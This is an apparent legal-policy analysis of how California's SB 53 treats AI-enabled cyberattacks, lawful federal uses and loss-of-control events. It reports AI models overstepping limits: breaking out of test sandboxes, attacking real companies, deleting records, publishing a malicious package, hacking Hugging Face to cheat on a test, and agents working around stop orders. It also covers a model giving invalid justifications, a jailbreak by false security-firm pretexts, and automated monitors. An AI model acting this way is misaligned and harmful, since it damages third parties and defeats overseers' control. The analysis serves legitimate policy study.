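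In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the concessions to opponents, but it did not explain why the bill no longer covered assistance. One possible reason, though not a very convincing one, is that assistance is hard to define, because code that tests a network's defenses can also help someone attack it. The casualty and damage thresholds already exclude ordinary security work, and the first pathway covers help with CBRN weapons despite a similar overlap with legitimate science.

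In AGORA's copy of the Act, the Legislature's findings on malicious uses and malfunctions give "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" as an example. This phrase seems to cover human hackers who use AI tools. A court can use findings to help interpret an unclear phrase, but it can't use them to restore a word that lawmakers removed.

### What makes oversight meaningful

SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful" or "cyberattack", and it doesn't specify whose oversight counts. In AI policy, "human oversight" usually means that a responsible person keeps a system in check. On that reading, an attacker's supervision of their own attack wouldn't count, and the Act would cover most of what the condition seems to leave out. But the text requires only that the oversight be human, and dropping "assist" would have achieved little if an attacker's supervision didn't count. The plainer reading is that it does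 count. Oddly, an attack would then fall outside the definition if the criminal managed it closely, but not if the criminal started it and left it unattended.

Choosing an attack's target shouldn't be enough to count as oversight. Almost every agent gets its goal from someone, so if choosing the target were enough, the second pathway would cover only attacks that a model started on its own. The third pathway, on evading control, probably covers many of those already.

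An attack in which a person approves only a few steps is harder to classify. The condition isn't met if a person provides any meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision, so one real decision during an attack might be enough to defeat it. But "meaningful" must exclude some involvement, most obviously that of a person who clicks "approve" without looking. A sensible test is whether the person knew enough, and had enough time, to change what the model did next.

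Whether an attack counts as unsupervised also depends on how much of it a court considers. Suppose an agent works alone for four hours between approvals. The approvals count if the relevant conduct is the whole campaign, but if it is a single break-in during those four hours, nobody supervised it. The text allows a court to consider the break-in separately, because a single incident can involve several pieces of conduct, and the Act's instruction to interpret it liberally favors this reading. A developer would object that this treats any pause in supervision as a lack of supervision.

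### What a $1 billion attack looks like

Conventional attacks have already caused losses above SB 53's property threshold. The clearest example is the February 2025 theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which the FBI attributed to North Korea. The theft was a loss of intangible property and took place in one operation.

Other famous cases are harder to classify. NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, including both wrecked computer systems and lost business. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments in the United States, cost its parent company about $3 billion. A 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, mainly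 because factories stopped. Much of the cost of the last two attacks would count only if a court treated lost business as lost property.

NotPetya also shows how much the autonomy condition leaves out. Once released, it spread without human guidance. If hackers had used a frontier model to write NotPetya and then released it themselves, the model would only have assisted them, and ordinary software would have carried out the attack. SB 53 probably doesn't cover the risk of such an attack, even one that causes $10 billion in damage. It would cover the risk of a model moving from network to network by itself and choosing what to destroy.

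None of the AI cases below had reported losses near $1 billion. But the Act also covers foreseeable risks, so a small attack can still be evidence that a developer should plan for a large one. To test the definition on these cases, we assume that the models involved were above the computing threshold.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. The operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

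Anthropic estimated that its AI, Claude, did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, broke in, and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

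Those few minutes probably counted as meaningful supervision. The approvals came at points where the operators could have stopped or redirected the operation, and they had good reason to check Claude's work because its output sometimes included invented results or passwords that didn't work. Anthropic called this "autonomous operations with human supervision". On the more natural reading, then, the best-documented AI espionage campaign of 2025 falls outside the second pathway, though a court that looked at each unsupervised stretch separately could decide otherwise.

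The damage threshold is a separate obstacle. Anthropic reported stolen data but no deaths, injuries or financial losses. Whether copying a file amounts to "loss of" property is also debatable when the owner still has the original.

The campaign is better evidence of future risk. An attacker who could tolerate more mistakes could have skipped the approvals, and one who wanted to damage a chemical manufacturer could have used the same kind of access for sabotage. At the time, Anthropic called Claude's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. So the campaign made an unsupervised attack foreseeable but is weaker evidence that such an attack could cause $1 billion in damage.

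SB 53 would require a developer to consider a version of this campaign that ran without a human supervisor, but the developer could leave out the campaign as it happened. Anthropic published its account of the campaign voluntarily, as it did with *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on later attempts to misuse Claude. SB 53 doesn't require a company to keep publishing about attacks that people direct.

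### Models that broke into real companies during tests

The 2026 testing incidents caused less alarm about enemies, but they fit the autonomy condition much better. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed the events at Hugging Face. Anthropic later found a fourth.

In each case, Anthropic had given Claude a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, it did. According to Anthropic's September assessment:

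- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into other organizations' accounts and stopped once it realized they were real.
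- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the models alternated between reasoning and acting with no human turns. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. The fourth dated from January, but the company didn't find it until August. People had designed and started the exercises, but nobody was supervising the attacks in any ordinary sense.

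The Act requires *human* oversight, so the isolated test environment doesn't count, though a developer might argue that it does. A barrier that people set up beforehand isn't a person watching. Automated monitors don't count either. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block a model's actions as they happen, reliably caught this behavior. Such monitors reduce the risk, and a company should describe them as safeguards, but an attack still falls within the second pathway unless a person acts on what they detect.

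Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation also shouldn't matter much. For murder or theft, the Act's test is whether the conduct would be a crime if a human had done it, which brings in questions of intent. The Act has no such test for cyberattacks, so the Mythos 5 run looks like one whatever the model took its surroundings to be.

The reported harm was small. Anthropic gave no dollar figure, but a few breached systems and deleted records amount to far less than $1 billion in damage. On foreseeability, the Mythos 5 case is the most worrying of the four because Mythos 5 used the repository that supplies most software written in the programming language Python. Fifteen systems installed its package, but a malicious package there could reach far more.

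Before these incidents, Anthropic could have argued that nobody foresaw such behavior, but it no longer can. It acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned of misbehavior this severe, although it had reported milder forms. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one exercise. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time.

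Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to hack anything, and it found that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. These are fair reasons to rate the risk from released products lower, but they are less informative about testing, where developers deliberately switch those safeguards off, and SB 53 covers a developer's own use of its models. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes that case because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

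Meta and Google have had similar incidents, which raise the same two questions. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. If no person was following what the model did, the conduct fits the second pathway, and the actual damage matters less than how far such an attack could have spread.

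The Hugging Face breach raises a slightly different problem, that of late oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. Oversight that exists on paper but responds too late is hard to call meaningful. If it were enough, a developer could avoid the second pathway by having someone review the logs a week after the attack.

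### An extortion attack run by an agent

Criminals have also used an agent with very little supervision. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), an analysis from the security company Sysdig, describes what the company considers the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent ran from start to finish. The agent broke into one server and used it to reach another of the victim's systems, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted databases and left a ransom note. It did not keep the encryption key, so the victim couldn't recover those records even by paying.

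A person chose the victim, set up the servers behind the operation, and supplied a database password from an earlier break-in, according to HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*. With these details, Clark corrected early coverage that had described an attack without any human oversight.

All of that happened before or around the start of the attack, and none of it was supervision of what the agent did afterwards. Sysdig saw the agent diagnose a failed login and fix it within 31 seconds, too fast for a person to have written the correction. On the reading that fits the Act best, JadePuffer (Sysdig's name for the attacker) therefore falls within the second pathway, even though a human started the attack.

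Sysdig, though, could see only the commands that reached the victims' machines, not the attacker's side of the operation. The 31-second correction shows that nobody typed it, but someone may still have been watching the whole time, ready to step in. This problem will be common because the attacker usually holds the evidence of whether oversight was meaningful. A developer that hosts the model may have useful records, but it won't if the attacker runs a downloaded copy.

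Sysdig did not name the victim or estimate the loss, and it described damage to only one organization's systems. The attack would be far below the threshold unless that organization was extraordinarily important. Clark expects agents to make such attacks more common because they can try old weaknesses on neglected systems with little effort. But many small attacks would probably not count together as a "single incident". JadePuffer is therefore evidence of a foreseeable catastrophe only if one such operation could spread through shared software or reach a target that many others depend on.

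### What developers can now foresee

By late 2026, a leading developer would struggle to argue that a large unsupervised attack was unforeseeable. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defined that level partly by what a model could do without human intervention, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, which is close to the second pathway. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first. This reduces the risk but also confirms that the company took it seriously.

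The companies behind an August 2026 letter on cyber defense predicted that AI attacks would grow in number and complexity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with lead author Scott Singer, predicts that incidents will become "more frequent and consequential" as models improve.

These forecasts also reduce the practical effect of the autonomy condition. A model that can do 90 percent of an attack under supervision can often do all of it unsupervised, so a developer that honestly assesses unsupervised attacks will learn much of what it needs to know about supervised ones. But stopping a runaway agent takes isolation and monitoring, while stopping a skilled criminal also takes checks on who is using the model and for what. A framework could meet SB 53's requirements and still include little about stopping skilled criminals.

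### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company had found mathematical weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures the internet. Both discoveries came from tests of unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they are replacing the cryptography in their own systems faster and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

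An attack on cryptography that banks or software companies rely on may not be a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even though it could plausibly cause more than $1 billion of damage. The public-information exclusion doesn't apply, because the information isn't public.

Finding a mathematical weakness isn't a cyberattack, because nobody has broken into anything. The companies also credited the discoveries to researchers who were testing models. They did not explain how much people directed the work, but someone evidently set the tests and recognized what the results meant. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an earlier case, likewise credited researchers who used a model to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. Those attacks put no live system at risk.

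What matters under the Act is what could foreseeably happen next:

| Possible misuse | Does it fit the second pathway? |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the researchers' notes and uses them against a bank | No, because a person carries out the attack |
| A hacker gets a model to find a similar weakness, then exploits it | No, because the model only assists |
| A hacker tells a model to rob a bank and leaves it to find and exploit a weakness alone | Yes |
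| A model uses the weakness during an unsupervised test and damages real systems | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they are strengthening safeguards to stop their models "from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography". The July 2025 bill would probably have covered this risk, which is in the table's second row, as assistance with a cyberattack. Under the enacted text, a large frontier developer has to assess only the risks in the last two rows. If it assessed them for an unreleased model, it would also have to send OES a confidential summary. The companies probably did not have to report the discovery to OES as a critical safety incident, because they described no harm and no deception by a model.

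Mathematicians have always looked for weaknesses in cryptography, and finding them early helps defenders. A developer could fairly object on these grounds, and they are a reason to allow the research, but they don't explain why a law about disclosing catastrophic risks should distinguish between a model that exploits a weakness and one that reveals it to a thief.

### Public exploit code and borrowed tools

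The exclusions rule out few attacks that meet the autonomy condition. The public-information exclusion probably doesn't cover a model's actions, and in both the JadePuffer attack and the 2025 espionage campaign, the AI mostly carried out the attack itself instead of explaining public code to someone. Both attacks did draw on public material. JadePuffer relied on flaws that were already public, one of them since 2021, and Clark found none of its techniques new. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools.

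The exclusion might matter if a frontier model supplied public code to a smaller AI agent that then carried out a cyberattack without supervision. Even then, the developer would first argue that the frontier model did not engage in the attack.

The other-software exclusion looks more promising for developers, because attackers nearly always build other programs around a model. In the espionage campaign, a custom framework divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own, gave them to copies of Claude and tracked the results. A developer could argue that the framework carried out the attack and Claude only performed routine tasks, but Claude did most of the tactical work, so its contribution to any resulting harm would be material under the usual causal tests.

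The third exclusion can apply to a lawful cyber operation by a US federal agency, but not to one by a foreign government.

### How the European code treats help to attackers

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, takes the approach that California dropped. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Its chapter on safety and security lists "cyber offence" among the risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess, and describes it as the risk that a model *enables* large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including by making them much easier for malicious people. Its examples include automated discovery of vulnerabilities.

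The table compares the texts for attacks that cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident.

| The model's part | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with nobody supervising | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Does most of the work while a person approves key steps | Covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Writes a destructive program that a person releases | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
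| Finds a secret weakness that a person exploits | Covered | Not covered | Covered |

The EU code counts only attacks that are large-scale and sophisticated, which might exclude an attack like JadePuffer that used old techniques against a single victim. But the code has no $1 billion threshold, and it calls for companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days. Under that rule, some of the 2026 testing incidents might have been reportable in Europe even though they did not qualify in California.

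SB 53 expressly covers models that a company uses only internally, whereas the EU's duties may not, because they generally depend on a company placing a model on the European market. This difference matters when the most capable models, including those behind the cryptography findings, are unreleased.

A company that has signed the EU code must assess whether its AI could help human hackers anyway, and it may find it simpler to use one framework in both California and the EU. Californians would then benefit from the European rule. But companies send the full European documents to the EU's AI Office, and they need to publish only summaries, and only where necessary to manage the risk. SB 53 requires companies to publish the framework itself, but it does not require them to publish a section on helping human hackers.

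## What does the exclusion for lawful federal activity remove?

The exclusion for lawful federal activity is the only one that depends on who is acting. Under SB 53, the risk that a foreign army could use a frontier model for an unsupervised cyberattack that causes $3 billion of damage can count as a catastrophic risk, but the risk that a US agency could lawfully launch the same attack is excluded.

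The exclusion goes further than the Constitution requires. It frees developers from assessing what federal agencies might lawfully do with their models, but not what anyone else might do with the same capabilities. It therefore matters most for models that only the government uses.

### Lawful under which law?

SB 53 doesn't define any part of the phrase "lawful activity of the federal government". "Lawful" most naturally means lawful under US law, including the Constitution and federal statutes. It can hardly require compliance with foreign law as well, because spying and sabotage usually break the target country's law, and the exclusion would cover almost no intelligence work if it did. Whether it requires compliance with international law is less certain, since US courts enforce some treaties and not others.

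The Act also doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. A developer assessing risk has to predict whether an agency will act lawfully, often without knowing the agency's plans or seeing its legal advice, which may be classified. Courts generally presume that officials act lawfully, and most developers will probably make the same assumption. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful federal activity, but few companies will publish a prediction that a federal agency will break the law when that agency is an important customer.

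### Whose activity counts?

A federal agency's own operations clearly count as government activity, whether the agency is military or civilian. A federal employee's theft of a pathogen for private revenge does not. The exclusion doesn't mention state, local or foreign governments, so a developer must still consider what a city police force or the British army might do with its model. National Guard troops could be inside or outside the exclusion, because they sometimes serve under a governor and sometimes under the president.

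It is harder to tell whether the exclusion covers contractors' work. Section 5(d) of the Act, in AGORA's copy, refers to "a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer", so lawmakers mentioned contracts when they had them in mind. The exclusion mentions only the government's activity, and a company's work doesn't become the government's just because the government pays for it. But agencies do much of their work through companies, so a sensible test is whether the agency directs the work or only buys the result.

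Building a model for a federal agency is the developer's own activity, not the government's. But the exclusion applies to risk from federal activity, and much of the danger in such a model comes from how the agency uses it. The developer can therefore exclude risks from the agency's lawful uses, but not the risk of an accident during training or a theft from its own servers, even if the Pentagon ordered the model.

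### What the Constitution already protects

Even without the exclusion, California couldn't order the Pentagon to write a frontier AI framework. Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, a state can't regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or the companies it deals with. The US Supreme Court developed the doctrine from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), for example, the court held that Maryland couldn't require a post office driver to get a state license.

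But SB 53 places its duties on private developers, whom the doctrine protects much less. In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court upheld state rules that made liquor suppliers report their shipments to military bases and label the bottles. The justices split five to four without a majority opinion, but the rules closely resemble a law that makes companies disclose information about products they sell to the military. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the court struck down a workers' compensation law that singled out people working for the federal government at a nuclear site. SB 53 doesn't single out federal work, because it applies to frontier developers whoever their customers are.

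States can still go too far when they regulate federal contractors. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court ruled against California's ban on private immigration detention centers because it would have overridden the federal government's decision to use them. Requiring a contractor to publish the weaknesses of a secret weapon might also interfere with federal operations, but requiring it to assess a risk, with the sensitive parts withheld, is much less intrusive.

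California could therefore probably have required developers to assess at least some military and intelligence uses. Other provisions of SB 53 already avoid conflicts with the federal government. The law does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and developers can redact published documents to protect national security. The exclusion would add almost nothing if it only restated the constitutional limit, so the better reading is that it also frees private developers from having to assess such uses.

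The exclusion also applies where the contract clause doesn't. That clause requires a contract between a federal body and the developer itself, but the Pentagon has often obtained Anthropic's models through other companies.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over whether "lawful" should be the only limit on military use of AI. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

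In fall 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous killing reliably, and that AI made surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

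Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a private company having a veto over military decisions. On 9 January 2026, he ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. In February he gave Anthropic a deadline and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers to protect national security.

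### Two rulings on the designation

Each law led to a case in a different court. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and the wider bans. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

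The judges disagreed about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered what the company did and not why. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who used deception. She warned that under the majority's approach, a contractor could be deemed a supply chain risk just for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

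On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The second designation stands in the meantime.

### Why "all lawful uses" matters for SB 53

Neither case was about SB 53, but the exclusion covers much the same uses as the Pentagon's contract term. The term lets an agency use the model for anything lawful, and the exclusion frees the developer from assessing the risks. A usage restriction is one of the few ways a developer can act on its own judgment that a lawful use is too dangerous. If the Pentagon gets the restriction removed, SB 53 doesn't require anything in its place.

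The match isn't perfect, because the Pentagon also wanted the same freedom for its contractors and subcontractors. A developer that agreed to this might still have to assess some of the contractors' and subcontractors' uses.

The appeals ruling also makes it riskier for a company to set its own limits. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that the military faces uncertainty if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable objection to usage restrictions but a weaker one to risk assessments, because writing an assessment doesn't stop an operation.

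The rulings also show how hard it is to know what is lawful. Hegseth made both designations in the same week and for much the same reasons, yet two courts reached opposite conclusions about whether he had violated the First Amendment. A developer can't expect to predict more reliably whether a secret operation will be lawful.

Even without the exclusion, SB 53 would leave out most of what Anthropic wanted to prohibit. Mass surveillance isn't one of the pathways. Autonomous killing fits the second pathway only if it would be murder for a human to do it, and lawfully killing an enemy in war isn't murder. If a weapon's use were murder, it wouldn't be lawful, so the exclusion wouldn't apply. The exclusion has more effect on cyberattacks, which needn't be crimes to count, and on work with CBRN weapons.

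### An agency's cyber operation

Suppose a US military unit tells a frontier model to disable the computers at an enemy port and lets it work unsupervised. The attack spreads to shipping companies around the world and destroys $3 billion of property. If the operation was lawful, the exclusion removes this risk from the definition of "catastrophic risk", even if the operation was poorly planned. If officers had closely supervised the model, the second pathway probably wouldn't have covered the attack even without the exclusion.

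Federal agencies already have access to models with strong hacking skills. The National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling.

The developer would still have to assess whether criminals could use the model for an unsupervised attack of this kind. For a model on general sale, the developer would learn much of what it needed to know about military use from that assessment. It would learn less about a special version with different safeguards. Anthropic's commercial models have safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

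### Biodefense research by a contractor

Researchers sometimes make dangerous things to defend against them. In the late 1990s, the CIA had a contractor build a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and US officials disagreed about whether the international ban on biological weapons allowed it.

If a contractor used a frontier model in a similar project today, the developer would be unsure whether the work was lawful and whether it counted as the government's. There would be a strong case that it was the government's if an agency designed the project and supervised it closely, but a much weaker one if a company was doing its own research with a federal grant. If the exclusion didn't apply, the developer would have to assess any risk that met the rest of the definition.

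Most biodefense work is more routine. Help with an ordinary vaccine study probably isn't help with a weapon, so it falls outside the first pathway no matter who runs the laboratory. The exclusion wouldn't cover the risk of a model helping an employee use the laboratory's work to make a weapon for a private attack, because such an attack is neither lawful nor a government activity. The FBI concluded, for example, that a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001.

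### A model stolen from a federal system

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model from a federal network and sell it to a gang, which uses the model's expert-level help to make a nerve agent and kill 60 people. The risk came from the theft and the attack, neither of which was federal activity. The developer might argue that it came from the government's lawful decision to store the model, but on that reading the exclusion would cover almost any later misuse of a model that had once leaked from an agency.

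A developer could foresee such a theft. In 2017, attackers used EternalBlue, a leaked hacking tool widely attributed to the National Security Agency, to spread NotPetya and the WannaCry ransomware.

The developer would have to report the incident to OES because people died, but only after discovering it. Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses its models, so a developer in its position might not learn of a theft unless the government told it.

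### How the EU's exclusion differs

California's exclusion depends mainly on who is acting, while the EU's AI Act bases its exclusion on purpose. The Act excludes AI systems that companies supply or agencies use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and that exclusion covers private contractors as well as governments.

| Use | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| An army uses a system made only for military work | Excluded if the army is American and the use is lawful | Excluded |
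| A contractor runs a military AI system for the government | Unclear | Excluded |
| A national health agency uses a model to study disease | Excluded if the agency is a US federal one and the use is lawful | Not excluded |
| A company sells the same AI system to the army and the public | Lawful US military use is excluded, but other uses aren't | The product isn't excluded, but the army's use of it is |

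The EU's exclusion is wider for contractors and doesn't require the use to be lawful, but it is narrower for civilian agencies. The word "exclusively" means that a company can't take a commercial product outside the law by also selling it to an army. The two exclusions have a similar origin in federalism, since the EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries.

### Should federal uses be exempt?

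The best argument for the exclusion is that developers and state officials know too little to assess military operations. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and OES isn't a defense agency. The federal government has security clearances, inspectors general and congressional committees for this work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before operational use. Another argument is that a public account of how a military model could fail would help enemies.

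These arguments justify leaving operational decisions to the federal government, but not ignoring the risks of the model itself. A developer knows more than its customer about how it trained a model and which safeguards it removed. Secrecy is a reason to redact a document or keep it confidential, and SB 53 already allows both.

The exclusion also applies whether or not any federal agency has assessed the risk. SB 53 is stricter about relying on federal oversight for incident reporting. OES can let developers follow a federal standard instead of California's, but only if it is "substantially equivalent" or stricter.

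Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful federal activity can still be deadly, as the atomic tests in Nevada were. The whistleblower rules contain the same exclusion, so an employee who warns that a lawful military project could kill thousands may have no protection under the Act's rule on catastrophic risks. A federal law protects defense contractors' employees who report serious dangers to public safety related to their contracts, but only if they report to certain people, such as members of Congress or inspectors general.

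A narrower exclusion could have addressed most concerns about secrecy and federal authority. Lawmakers could have let developers leave federal operations out of their public documents while still requiring them to assess any model they built or modified for an agency. For classified work, the developer could have given the assessment to the agency instead of California.

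## Which loss-of-control events count?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to plan for a model escaping human control, but it seldom requires anyone to report an escape. The third pathway covers the risk of a frontier model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", if mass harm from a single incident is foreseeable. Reportable incidents are listed separately, and most of that list applies only after someone has died or been injured. The exclusions do little to narrow the pathway, but they can affect whether a developer must report a model's deception.

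### What the third pathway adds

Unlike the second pathway, the third doesn't require the model to act without human oversight, or its conduct to be a cyberattack or a crime. Suppose an agent runs the pumps at a waterworks while an engineer watches. The engineer notices that the water is becoming unsafe and orders the agent to stop, but it works around the order. The second pathway might not apply, because a person was supervising closely and changing pump settings isn't obviously a cyberattack or an assault. The third pathway applies because the agent evaded its user's control.

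A loss-of-control event must still meet the rest of the definition. A model that copies itself to an outside server has evaded control, but this creates a catastrophic risk only if the model could foreseeably go on to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

The single-incident rule is hard to apply if an escaped model does its damage slowly. If it stole $20 million from each of 100 companies over six months, the total would be $2 billion, but a developer could count 100 incidents. The text gives some support for counting only one, because it refers to "a single incident involving a frontier model" that evades control, so the escape could be the incident and the thefts its results.

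The word "or" in "developer or user" also makes it unclear whether the third pathway applies when the user controls the model but the developer doesn't. For example, a criminal might trick a model into ignoring its developer's safeguards and doing exactly what the criminal wants. If this counted as evasion, the third pathway would cover many of the human-directed cyberattacks that lawmakers left out of the second. The better reading is that it doesn't count, because the pathway requires the model to evade control, and here the criminal evaded it.

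### Exceeding instructions without trying to escape

SB 53 doesn't define "evading" or "control". In ordinary English, evasion often suggests a purpose, as when a driver evades the police. But an AI agent may get past a barrier only because it blocks the agent's task. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents that hacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would let them cheat on a test, so freedom from OpenAI's control was apparently just a means to that end.

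The Act's text doesn't mention an intention to escape, though a court could require one. Its list of framework contents, in AGORA's copy, includes risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which describes what the model does, not why. A test based on intention would also be hard to apply, because a model's stated reasons may be unreliable. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a British government test. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

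A workable test for evasion is whether the model got past a limit set by its developer or user, or kept going when they tried to stop it. Evasion can't mean every departure from instructions, because that would include ordinary software errors.

| What the model does | Has it evaded control? |
|---|---|
| Misreads an instruction, deletes the wrong files and stops when told to | No |
| Breaks out of a test environment because a researcher asked it to | No |
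| Breaks out of a test environment to find the answers to the test | Yes |
| Attacks strangers through internet access that its testers allowed | Disputed |
| Works around an order to stop so that it can finish its task | Yes |

One event can include both permitted and unpermitted steps. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model, made by Anthropic, to escape from an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape and the message, so only reaching the wider internet could be evasion.

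The incident rules use a different phrase, "loss of control", which is probably broader. For example, if a faulty update disables the off switch, a company can lose control of a model that has done nothing to evade it. The enacted law does not require developers to maintain an off switch, or to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. SB 1047 would have required the off switch, as Mission Local notes, and July 2025 amendments to SB 53 would have required the disclosure, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

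### When a developer must report a loss of control

The duty to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury doesn't depend on catastrophic risk, so the thresholds, pathways and exclusions in that term's definition don't limit it. If a federal agency lawfully using a model to run a warehouse loses control of the model, and a worker breaks an arm as a result, the developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it.

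The exclusions could still indirectly affect reporting, because the deadline clock starts when a company discovers an incident. A company that leaves a risk out of its framework may not monitor for it, and may never learn that an incident has happened.

If a loss of control injures no one, the developer usually has to report it only if the model deceived the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. The deception must also have occurred outside a test designed to elicit it, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". The exclusions from the definition of catastrophic risk therefore apply here too. For example, if the only danger the deception reveals comes from a lawful federal operation, that danger isn't a catastrophic risk, and the developer doesn't have to report the deception under this item.

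| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| An agent ignores an order to stop, and a machine it controls breaks a worker's arm | Yes |
| A model escapes and openly destroys $900 million of a bank's records | Probably not |
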